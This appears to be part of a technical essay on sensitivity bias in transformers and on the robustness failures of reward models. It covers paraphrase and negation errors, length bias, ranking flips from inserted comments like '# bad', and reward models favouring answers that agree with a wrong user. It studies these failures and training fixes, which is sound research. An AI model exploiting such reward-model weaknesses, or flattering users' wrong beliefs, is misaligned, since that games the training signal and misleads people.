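### When noise makes the best predictor too simple

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead training to the wrong function. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with noisy inputs in *Trapped by Simplicity*. They drew random bit strings, computed their correct labels, and then flipped each bit with probability p. The model was trained on the altered strings with the original labels and tested on unaltered strings.

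With enough noise, the target is no longer the best predictor of the training labels. For example, suppose the target is AND on two bits and each bit is flipped with probability p = 0.3. If the model sees 11, the original string was 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so "false" is the better prediction. It is also the best prediction for every other input, so the best predictor has average sensitivity 0, compared with 1 for AND. In general, the best predictor is the sign of the noise-averaged target, and this averaging weakens high frequencies. Peters and colleagues prove that for a random function on n bits, where n is large, p = 0.2 lowers the average sensitivity from 0.5n to about 0.34n.

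PARITY, and MAJORITY on an odd number of bits, are exceptions because each is still the best predictor of its own output when the input is noisy. On three tasks where the target was the majority of three or five relevant bits, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of ten bits, transformers usually failed to learn the target. They predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible, so they had learned a function that predicts well on noisy strings but not on clean ones.

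These failures don't prove that the preference for low sensitivity is responsible, because a learner without that preference would also choose a wrong function if that function predicted the training labels better. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target whose best predictor under noise is less sensitive than the target but hardly more accurate.

Their target outputs 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones. The other six bits are irrelevant, and p is 0.2. When two of the relevant bits in the model's input are ones, there is about a 52% chance that three or four were ones in the original string, so the best predictor outputs 1 there as well. Direct calculation gives the following values.

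| Function | Outputs 1 for | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 or 4 ones | 62.0% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Best predictor under noise | 2, 3 or 4 ones | 62.4% | 89% | 2.6 |

Transformers moved toward the less sensitive function and failed to learn the target. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data.

### Why rewarding sensitivity helps

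The abstract of *Trapped by Simplicity* states that transformers can escape with a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions. Such a penalty would push them further toward the wrong function. The experiment did the opposite, as the main text describes. It added a term of approximately

−λ · (sensitivity of the model)

to the loss, which training tries to minimise. Higher sensitivity therefore lowers the loss, and the penalty falls on low-sensitivity solutions.

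The term helps because the two functions are so close in accuracy. If the loss were the error rate, the wrong function's loss would be lower by about 0.004. The target's sensitivity is 0.875 higher, so any λ above about 0.0044 would give the target the lower total loss. The term also offsets the transformer's bias toward the less sensitive function.

Too large a λ creates a new problem. PARITY on all 14 bits predicts the labels no better than chance, but its sensitivity is 14. In the same simplified calculation, it has a lower total than the target once λ exceeds about 0.011. This may be why only a narrow range of λ worked in the experiment. (The experiment used a different loss, so its best value of about 1 is not comparable with these numbers.)

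The term did not help with the majority of four bits at p = 0.32. In that case, the best predictor under noise is much more accurate on the noisy data than the target is, and transformers failed for many values of λ.

All of these experiments used random bit strings and independent flips. At noise rates below about 10%, the best predictor of a random target was usually still the target itself, so occasional typos in a text dataset may not have this effect. Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy training text could hinder language models in learning arithmetic, but they did not test this.

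### More missed jumps than false jumps

None of these experiments tested reward models, so applying their results to reward models is an inference. So is applying them to most text classifiers in current use, which start from pretrained language models. Vasudeva and colleagues note that pretraining data can also affect a model's biases, and Hahn and colleagues found that pretraining helped models on high-sensitivity tasks.

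A simple identity shows what to expect from a classifier that is less sensitive than its target. Suppose each text has one of two labels, and we draw pairs of neighbouring texts in any way we like. In some pairs both the correct label and the predicted label change, and in others neither does. In the remaining pairs only one of them changes, which is a missed jump or a false jump. Therefore

P(correct label changes) − P(predicted label changes) = P(missed jump) − P(false jump).

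If the classifier changes its label less often than the target, missed jumps must outnumber false ones. In the noisy-input example, flipping one bit of a clean string produces a missed jump at 1.31 positions on average and a false jump at 0.44. The difference, 0.875, equals the difference in average sensitivity.

The identity also gives a minimum error rate on uniformly random strings of n bits. Each wrongly labelled string affects only n pairs of neighbours, so if a classifier's average sensitivity is lower than the target's by a, the classifier must be wrong on at least a/(2n) of all strings. For example, if the target has 4 sensitive positions out of 20 on average and the classifier has 2, the classifier is wrong on at least 5% of strings. When the target is PARITY, a constant classifier's error rate equals this minimum, which is half of all strings.

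A preference for low sensitivity therefore makes missed jumps more likely where the target is sensitive and the training data can be fitted with or without that sensitivity. Suppose a reward model's training data contain no pairs of answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine. A function that reacts to the dose and one that ignores it can both fit the data, and the preference favours the one that ignores it. If the data contain many such pairs, the model must react to the dose to fit them. For insensitive targets, such as the topic of a news report, the same preference should reduce errors.

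However, showing that transformers are less sensitive than LSTMs doesn't show that they are less sensitive than the target function. A transformer could have half the sensitivity of an LSTM and still have more false jumps than missed ones.

### What the preference does not rule out

A model can have low sensitivity to single-token replacements and still depend on an irrelevant cue if the cue occurs several times. In the artificial texts with three copies of the sparse token, no single replacement changed the label, but replacing all three copies reversed it. If a reward model's training data contain good answers that repeat a polite phrase, the model could learn to depend on the phrase in the same way. Measuring block sensitivity would reveal this dependence because it allows several tokens to change together.

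The preference also doesn't exclude isolated false jumps, since a mistake on a single string barely changes a model's average sensitivity.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee on bit strings, but it depends on maximum sensitivity. If each bit flips with probability 5%, the output of a function with maximum sensitivity S changes with probability at most (1 − 0.9^(S²))/2. For a function on 20 bits whose output differs on only one string, the bound is practically 50%, although such noise almost never changes the function's output on a random string. Their experiments measured average sensitivity, so they don't show that maximum sensitivity is low enough for the guarantee to be useful.

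One-string functions also meet the condition Kövér and colleagues derived for a constant of zero in layer normalisation, which is that enough strings have sensitivity 0. On n bits, only the special string and its n neighbours have nonzero sensitivity. The other 2ⁿ − n − 1 strings have sensitivity 0, and their number eventually exceeds any power of n.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformer can learn every function that meets this condition. A one-string function can still be hard to learn, because a training set that lacks the special string gives no information about that string.

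The result for a positive constant does matter for very long inputs, where a single flip can no longer change a fixed transformer's score by much, so one change can't cause a large false jump. The same limit should apply to tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but it may take effect only at lengths far beyond those used in practice. Where it does, it also prevents large correct jumps, so the model will miss any that the target makes after one change.

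## Which documented failures are sharp under which definition

Researchers have documented false and missed jumps in reward models and language models. Most studies report how often a model ranks two responses correctly or how often its answer changes, but they rarely report slopes. To decide whether such a failure is sharp, we also need to know how far apart the texts are, which depends on how we measure distance.

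Slopes under different distances have different units, so comparing them requires a common standard. The slope of the correct response to an inserted "not" can serve as one, because a good model has to respond to that insertion. Here, a false jump counts as steep under a given distance if its slope is about as large as that standard, and as gentle if its slope is much smaller.

### Small edits and full paraphrases

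RewardBench is a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these texts in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, then measured how often reward models still scored the better response higher. Of the ten models tested, seven score each response separately, and three are language models that compare two responses directly.

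The table shows some results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leading reward models in December 2024. The starting accuracy varies because some changes apply only to certain kinds of prompts.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | 91% | 89% |
| One letter replaced in 30% of words | 91% | 85% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased by a language model | 91% | 75% |
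| Letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped between correct and incorrect maths solutions | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better program, "# good" after each line of the worse one | 93% | 22% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |

Deleting one word lowered none of the ten models' scores by more than 4 percentage points, while paraphrasing lowered most of them by between 8 and 16. But paraphrasing takes many more edits. In the paper's example, changing "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" takes seven word edits. Paraphrasing the better response takes two more and the worse response nine, for a total of 18, while deleting a word from each of the three texts takes three. If this example were typical, the Skywork model would lose 16/18 ≈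 0.9 points per edit from paraphrasing and 2/3 ≈ 0.7 from deletion, so the two failures would be about equally steep.

The paraphrase failure is much steeper than the deletion failure when distance is measured by change in meaning, because a good paraphrase changes almost nothing that matters, while a deletion can remove a verb or even a "not". The extreme case is swapping letters for lookalikes. A reader sees no difference, so the distance is zero and any change in the score is infinitely steep, even though the swap can take dozens of character edits.

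Accuracy can hide changes in the scores. Adding "# bad" to both programs in a pair may lower both scores, but the ranking stays the same if they fall by similar amounts. Overall accuracy also stays the same if one pair becomes wrong and another becomes right. Wu and colleagues found that some changes greatly altered the scores but had little effect on accuracy, and they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem.

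Other studies have found similar weaknesses. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), 21 of 26 reward models failed a statistical test of whether they remain suitable when chat texts are altered. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge a recorded trajectory against a written instruction. It separates paraphrases into word substitutions, changes in sentence structure and changes in perspective. Models trained as reward models were much more stable than general-purpose ones.

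The weakness isn't universal. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. When the solutions were rephrased or made wordier, the scores nearly always changed by less than 0.1. For comparison, the largest falls were about 1.

### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training loss:

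(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

Here r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x, s is the target score, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α is 10. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a paraphrase two edits away counts as much as one twenty edits away.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy on original texts, without and with the penalty | Accuracy on altered texts, without and with | Drop from paraphrasing, without and with |
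|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 5.0, 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 6.6, 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 11.8, 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 4.9, 5.5 points |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered texts in three of the four parts. Wu and colleagues emphasise that training on paraphrases also helped with very different changes. On ordinary chat, for example, the average drop from these other changes shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On difficult chat and reasoning, however, the drop from paraphrasing hardly changed, so the penalty must have helped there in some way other than making the model more stable under paraphrase.

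Accuracy on the original texts fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points in all four parts. The penalty may also have flattened some correct jumps, or the model without the penalty may have relied on quirks of the benchmark that inflated its original accuracy.

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same target score helped less than the penalty. On ordinary chat, it reduced the average drop across all changes from 15.3 points to 12.2, while the penalty reduced it to 7.9. The penalised model was also more useful for best-of-64 selection and for fine-tuning on the responses it chose. A language model judge preferred the resulting answers to those obtained with the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

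### CROME: training on both kinds of jump

The paraphrase penalty addresses only false jumps. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced CROME, a training method that also addresses missed jumps. A language model identifies five attributes that should affect the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to rank the better version higher.

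To reduce false jumps, CROME pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is now any use, so a difference in length or formatting should not make one score higher. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns it into a Bradley–Terry probability, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is smallest at Δ = 0. (The paper's formula for the total loss subtracts this term instead of adding it, which would reward large differences, but the text makes clear that the aim is to bring Δ close to 0.)

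Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 of the changes and used different language models for the paraphrases. This makes the two papers' percentages hard to compare. The table shows the results for models that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs.

| Training | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
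|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.7% |

CROME did better than the other two methods on 21 of the 23 changes. But it also improved accuracy on the unaltered texts by 6.6 points over standard training, so only part of the 12.7-point gain on altered texts reflects greater robustness. The changes reduced CROME's accuracy by 19.8% of its original value and RRM's by 21.5%, a fairly small difference.

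Training on the rewritten answers without ties did worse than every version that included ties, so teaching a model which changes matter doesn't seem to be enough to make it ignore the others.

### Missed negations and other small changes in meaning

Tests for missed jumps use pairs of similar texts with different correct labels. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues popularised this approach with contrast sets, in which experts slightly edit test examples, usually in ways that change the correct label. Other researchers had people rewrite film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment.

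*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models on such pairs. The models correctly labelled 78% to 90% of the reviews edited to become positive and 94% to 98% of the other texts. An error on one text of a pair was almost no help in predicting whether the model would be wrong on the other.

These figures give an estimate of how often the models missed a jump. With two labels, a model that gets exactly one text of such a pair right must have given both the same label. If the accuracies on the two texts are a and b and the errors are independent, this happens with probability

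a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

With a = 0.96 and b = 0.85, it is about 18%. Across the reported ranges, it is about 12% to 25% for edits toward positive sentiment and 4% to 11% for edits toward negative sentiment.

Some of these may not be mistakes by the models. All four models mislabelled the same 170 texts, whereas fewer than one such text would be expected if their errors were independent. For the 83 of these texts that had been edited to be positive, the models' explanations consistently pointed to remaining negativity or sarcasm, so some of the edits may not have fully changed the label.

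Failure rates are higher for negation alone. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" or a similar expression to questions that a model had answered correctly. The eight models they tested repeated their original answer 37% to 71% of the time, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. People rarely ask questions like this, so the rates may not reflect ordinary use, but they show that models can fail to respond to a one-word change that makes their previous answer wrong.

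Adding a negation does usually change the underlying scores. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". They compared the scores of two possible next words, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without the negation but only 45% to 58% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction.

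Suppose the wrong word's score leads by 5 without the negation and by 1 with it. One edit changes the gap by 4, which is steep, but the model still chooses the wrong word. The scores can therefore change a lot without changing the label when it should change.

The models also represent the negation internally. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in some of the later layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. Yoon and colleagues found that in one model, negation shifted the representation in similar directions across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift. When they subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.

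### Preference for length and style

Length bias is the tendency to score texts higher or lower because of their length. For systems that estimate translation quality, *Penalizing Length* (2025) defines it as the average predicted quality at a given length minus the true quality. These systems underrated long translations, and the error grew with length.

Reward models can be biased towards longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on correct maths solutions averaging 171 words and on longer versions of the same solutions averaging 477 words. All five had a length bias. An older model favoured the longer solutions, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length.

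A preference for length changes the score very little per edit. Going from 171 to 477 words takes at least 306 insertions, so if the longer version gains a full point, the slope is at most 1/306 = 0.003 per word. Under the position-by-position embedding distance, at least 306 positions change, so if the vectors at each of those positions are 1 apart, the texts are at least √306 = 17.5 apart, compared with 1.4 for a "not" inserted before the last word. A score that rises by the same amount with every word has no interactions between words, so all its variation is at frequency 1.

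The same preference looks steep under a distance based on meaning. The longer solution contains the same argument and answer, so an encoder that tracks content well would place the two versions close together.

Preferences for style can be much steeper per edit. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats takes only a few tokens but lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. Similarly, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures some style biases by counting exclamation marks and bold markers, and adding one exclamation mark is a single edit.

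*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. Each response, correct or incorrect, comes in three versions: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. A comparison is easy when the correct response is longer or more formatted, and hard when the incorrect response is. A model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy comparisons and poorly on the hard ones.

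Length bias seems to correspond to a fairly simple pattern in a reward model's last layer. Fein and colleagues took the average difference p between the representations of long and short solutions, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from every representation h:

h − (p · h) p.

Because the score is linear in h, this is the same as removing the component of the head's weight vector along p. In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy across the five models on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

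### Errors tied to a short phrase

The comments "# bad" and "# good" don't change what a program does. Since the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 93% to 22%, the comments must have reversed its ranking of at least 71% of the pairs. In the worst case, another model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%.

Adding the comment to a one-line program takes only two word edits, so this false jump is steep. The jump is less steep for longer programs because each line gets its own comment. The comments may work because the models treat the words as a judgment of the code, though the test doesn't show this directly.

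If programmers write such a comment in one in 100,000 responses and the comment changes the score by 0.6, it changes the average score by only 0.000006. As with the token "zq7x", the error starts to matter once something selects responses by their scores.

Common phrases can cause errors too. Fein and colleagues changed "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which adds seven words. When the correct answer included this phrase, accuracy in choosing it over incorrect answers fell by 22.6% on average. A correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, even if hedging might reasonably lower its score slightly. Chatbots often hedge, so this error has a substantial effect on average. Changing one word at a time could miss it, but block sensitivity allows the whole phrase to change at once.

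### Scores that stay the same when the content changes

*Reward Under Attack* also replaced the question while keeping the solution, so the solution no longer answered the question. Of the two process reward models, the one from the Skywork family usually lowered its score by about 0.8, while the one from the Qwen family mostly kept its high scores. The Qwen model gave much lower scores to some solutions with invented reasoning steps but hardly changed its scores for many others.

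This is a missed jump, but a low Lipschitz constant cannot explain it. Suppose the new question differs from the old one by 40 words and the correct score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The target's slope is then only 0.8/40 = 0.02 per edit, so even a very smooth model could fit it. With a missed negation, however, the full change in the correct score has to happen within one edit.

Single-token sensitivity would probably not reveal the error either. Replacing one word of a 40-word question often leaves its meaning mostly intact, so neither the correct score nor the model's score would change much. The two scores change differently only when a test replaces the whole question, which block sensitivity allows.

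### Errors that depend on a combination

Some errors arise only when two features occur together. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which a reward model ranked the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then preferred the answer that agreed with the user on 24% to 63% of the questions.

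The error depends on the suggestion and the response together. Let a be 1 for the correct response and −1 for the wrong one, and let u be 1 if the user suggests the correct answer and −1 if the user suggests the wrong one. The product ua is then 1 when the response agrees with the user. Suppose the reward model's score is

a + 1.2ua.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests the correct answer | 2.2 | −2.2 |
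| User suggests the wrong answer | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The model ranks the responses incorrectly whenever the user is wrong. But averaged over the two suggestions, the correct response scores 1 and the wrong one −1, as they should. Averaged over the two responses, the user's suggestion has no effect on the score. A test that varies one feature and averages over the other would therefore miss the error. In Fourier terms, the error 1.2ua is entirely at frequency 2. It is also probably steep per edit, because changing one word in the user's message can turn a correct suggestion into a wrong one.

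Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from the last layer with the method they used for length. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The difficulty seems to be that the direction that carries agreement also carries useful information. It isn't that agreement affects the score nonlinearly, because a head that reads the last layer is always linear.

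The theory behind CROME treats an answer as a list of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that the reward is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in them, which allows pairs of attributes to interact. An ideal rewritten answer flips one attribute and leaves the other quality attributes unchanged. The effect of the flip can depend on the other attributes, so seeing the same flip in different answers shows which pairs interact. The theory does not cover errors that depend on three attributes at once.

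### The cases under each definition

The table classifies each failure under four definitions. "Measured" means an experiment directly supports the entry, "derived" means the entry follows from a calculation like those above, and "judged" means it is an estimate without a measurement. For representation distance, the table uses an independent encoder, because a reward model with a linear head is always smooth in its own last layer.

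| Failure | Edit distance | Average sensitivity or frequency | Embedding distance | Representation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deleted word | gentle for most words (measured) | low (measured) | gentle (judged) | gentle (judged) |
| Full paraphrase | gentle (derived) | single-token changes can miss it (derived) | gentle (derived) | steep (judged) |
| Missed negation | target steep, model's answer often flat (measured) | model less sensitive than target (derived) | target steep (derived) | target steep (measured) |
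| Preference for length | gentle (derived) | low, at frequency 1 (derived) | gentle (derived) | steep (judged) |
| Rare phrase | steep in short texts (derived) | negligible (derived) | steep at the end of a short text (derived) | steep (judged) |
| Swapped question | target gentle, one model nearly flat (derived) | single-token changes can miss it (judged) | target gentle (derived) | target gentle (judged) |
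| Agreement with the user | steep (judged) | frequency 2 (derived) | steep (judged) | steep (judged) |

Only four of the 28 entries are measured. Two of these, both for deleted words, come from changes in accuracy, which can hide errors that cancel out. The measured entry for negation under representation distance comes from the sentence encoders that gave opposite instructions a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nobody seems to have measured the same failure under all four definitions.

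The entries for a rare phrase differ because only the average depends on how often the phrase occurs. The slope per edit matters more if an optimiser or an attacker chooses the texts.

A preference for length is gentle under every definition except the one based on meaning, but it can still do harm. At 0.003 points per word, a chatbot can gain a point by writing about 300 more words. Training can easily follow this slope because each added word raises the score a little, whereas it may never sample a rare phrase. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training with a reward model greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the original data.

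When a model misses a negation, the target changes sharply but the model's output does not, so a test that measures only changes in the output may make the model seem robust. Transformers' bias toward low sensitivity would make this error more likely where the training data contain few pairs of inputs that differ by a negation, but none of these studies tested whether this bias is the cause.

### Is the disagreement only verbal?

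One could object that these definitions don't really disagree, as long as each specifies the distance it uses. In a paraphrase failure, the output can change little per edit but a lot per unit of change in meaning.

The definitions don't contradict each other, but they lead developers to run different tests and penalise different changes in training. For example, a developer might limit a reward model with scores between 0 and 1 to a change of at most 0.05 per word edit.

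| Change | Word edits | Largest change in score allowed | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "# bad" to a one-line program | 2 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| Adding the phrase about not being sure | 7 | 0.35 | small |
| Paraphrasing the prompt and the worse response in the ocean example | 16 | 0.80 | about 0 |
| Expanding a solution from 171 to 477 words | at least 306 | 1 | about 0 |
| Adding "not" to a medical claim | 1 | 0.05 | nearly 1 |

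The limit nearly eliminates the error from the comment, hardly restricts the paraphrase error and does not affect the preference for length. It also makes the model miss the negation. If the correct scores for the two medical claims are 1 apart, the (D − Kd)/2 bound implies that the model's score for at least one of them is off by at least 0.475.

The limit wouldn't eliminate sycophancy either. If the correct and wrong responses differ by one word, it keeps their scores within 0.05 of each other, so a small preference for agreement can still reverse the ranking.

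The next table lists tests that would find each failure, tests that could miss it, and training methods aimed at it.

| Failure | Test that would find it | Test that could miss it | Training aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paraphrase | scoring whole paraphrases | changing one word at a time | penalty on score differences between paraphrases |
| Missed negation | pairs with different correct labels | any test that only checks stability | ranked pairs that differ in one attribute |
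| Preference for length | long and short versions of equally correct answers | changing one word at a time | removing the length direction |
| Rare phrase | searching for insertions that raise the score | random samples of ordinary text | limit on the change per edit |
| Swapped question | replacing the whole question | rewording the question | ranking relevant answers above answers to other questions |
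| Agreement with the user | varying suggestion and response together | varying one and averaging over the other | ranked pairs that include wrong suggestions |

Some of these methods have direct evidence. Wu and colleagues tested the paraphrase penalty, and Fein and colleagues tested removing the length direction. For negation, Yoon and colleagues trained language models to shift their preference further away from an answer the more confident the models had been in it. This reduced repeated answers and harmed general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. The suggestion for sycophancy is a judgement, because the studies above didn't test it.

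A reward model that gives every response the same score can even do well on a stability test. The ROBORMBENCH study treats accuracy and robustness to paraphrase as separate properties because a model can be stable and consistently wrong. Testing on pairs with different correct labels would show that the constant model cannot tell them apart.

Removing a bias can also introduce the opposite error. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between score and length but lowered overall accuracy. The methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Several biases often occur together, so correcting one can shift a model's reliance to another.

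The choice of distance also matters when developers prepare training data. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a method that makes surface edits to good responses, such as shortening redundant text, and measures how much the reward changes. Training then gives less weight to examples where the reward is too sensitive to these edits. The method checks that an edit has preserved the meaning mainly by requiring that enough tokens stay the same. The threshold is stricter for maths and code, where small edits can make a correct answer wrong.

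A check based on shared tokens uses something close to edit distance in place of meaning. If an edit accidentally added "not" to a 20-word answer, all the original tokens would remain, and the altered answer could pass. The method would then treat a correct drop in the reward as a fault. A faithful paraphrase that shares few words with the original would fail the check, so the method would never test the model on it.
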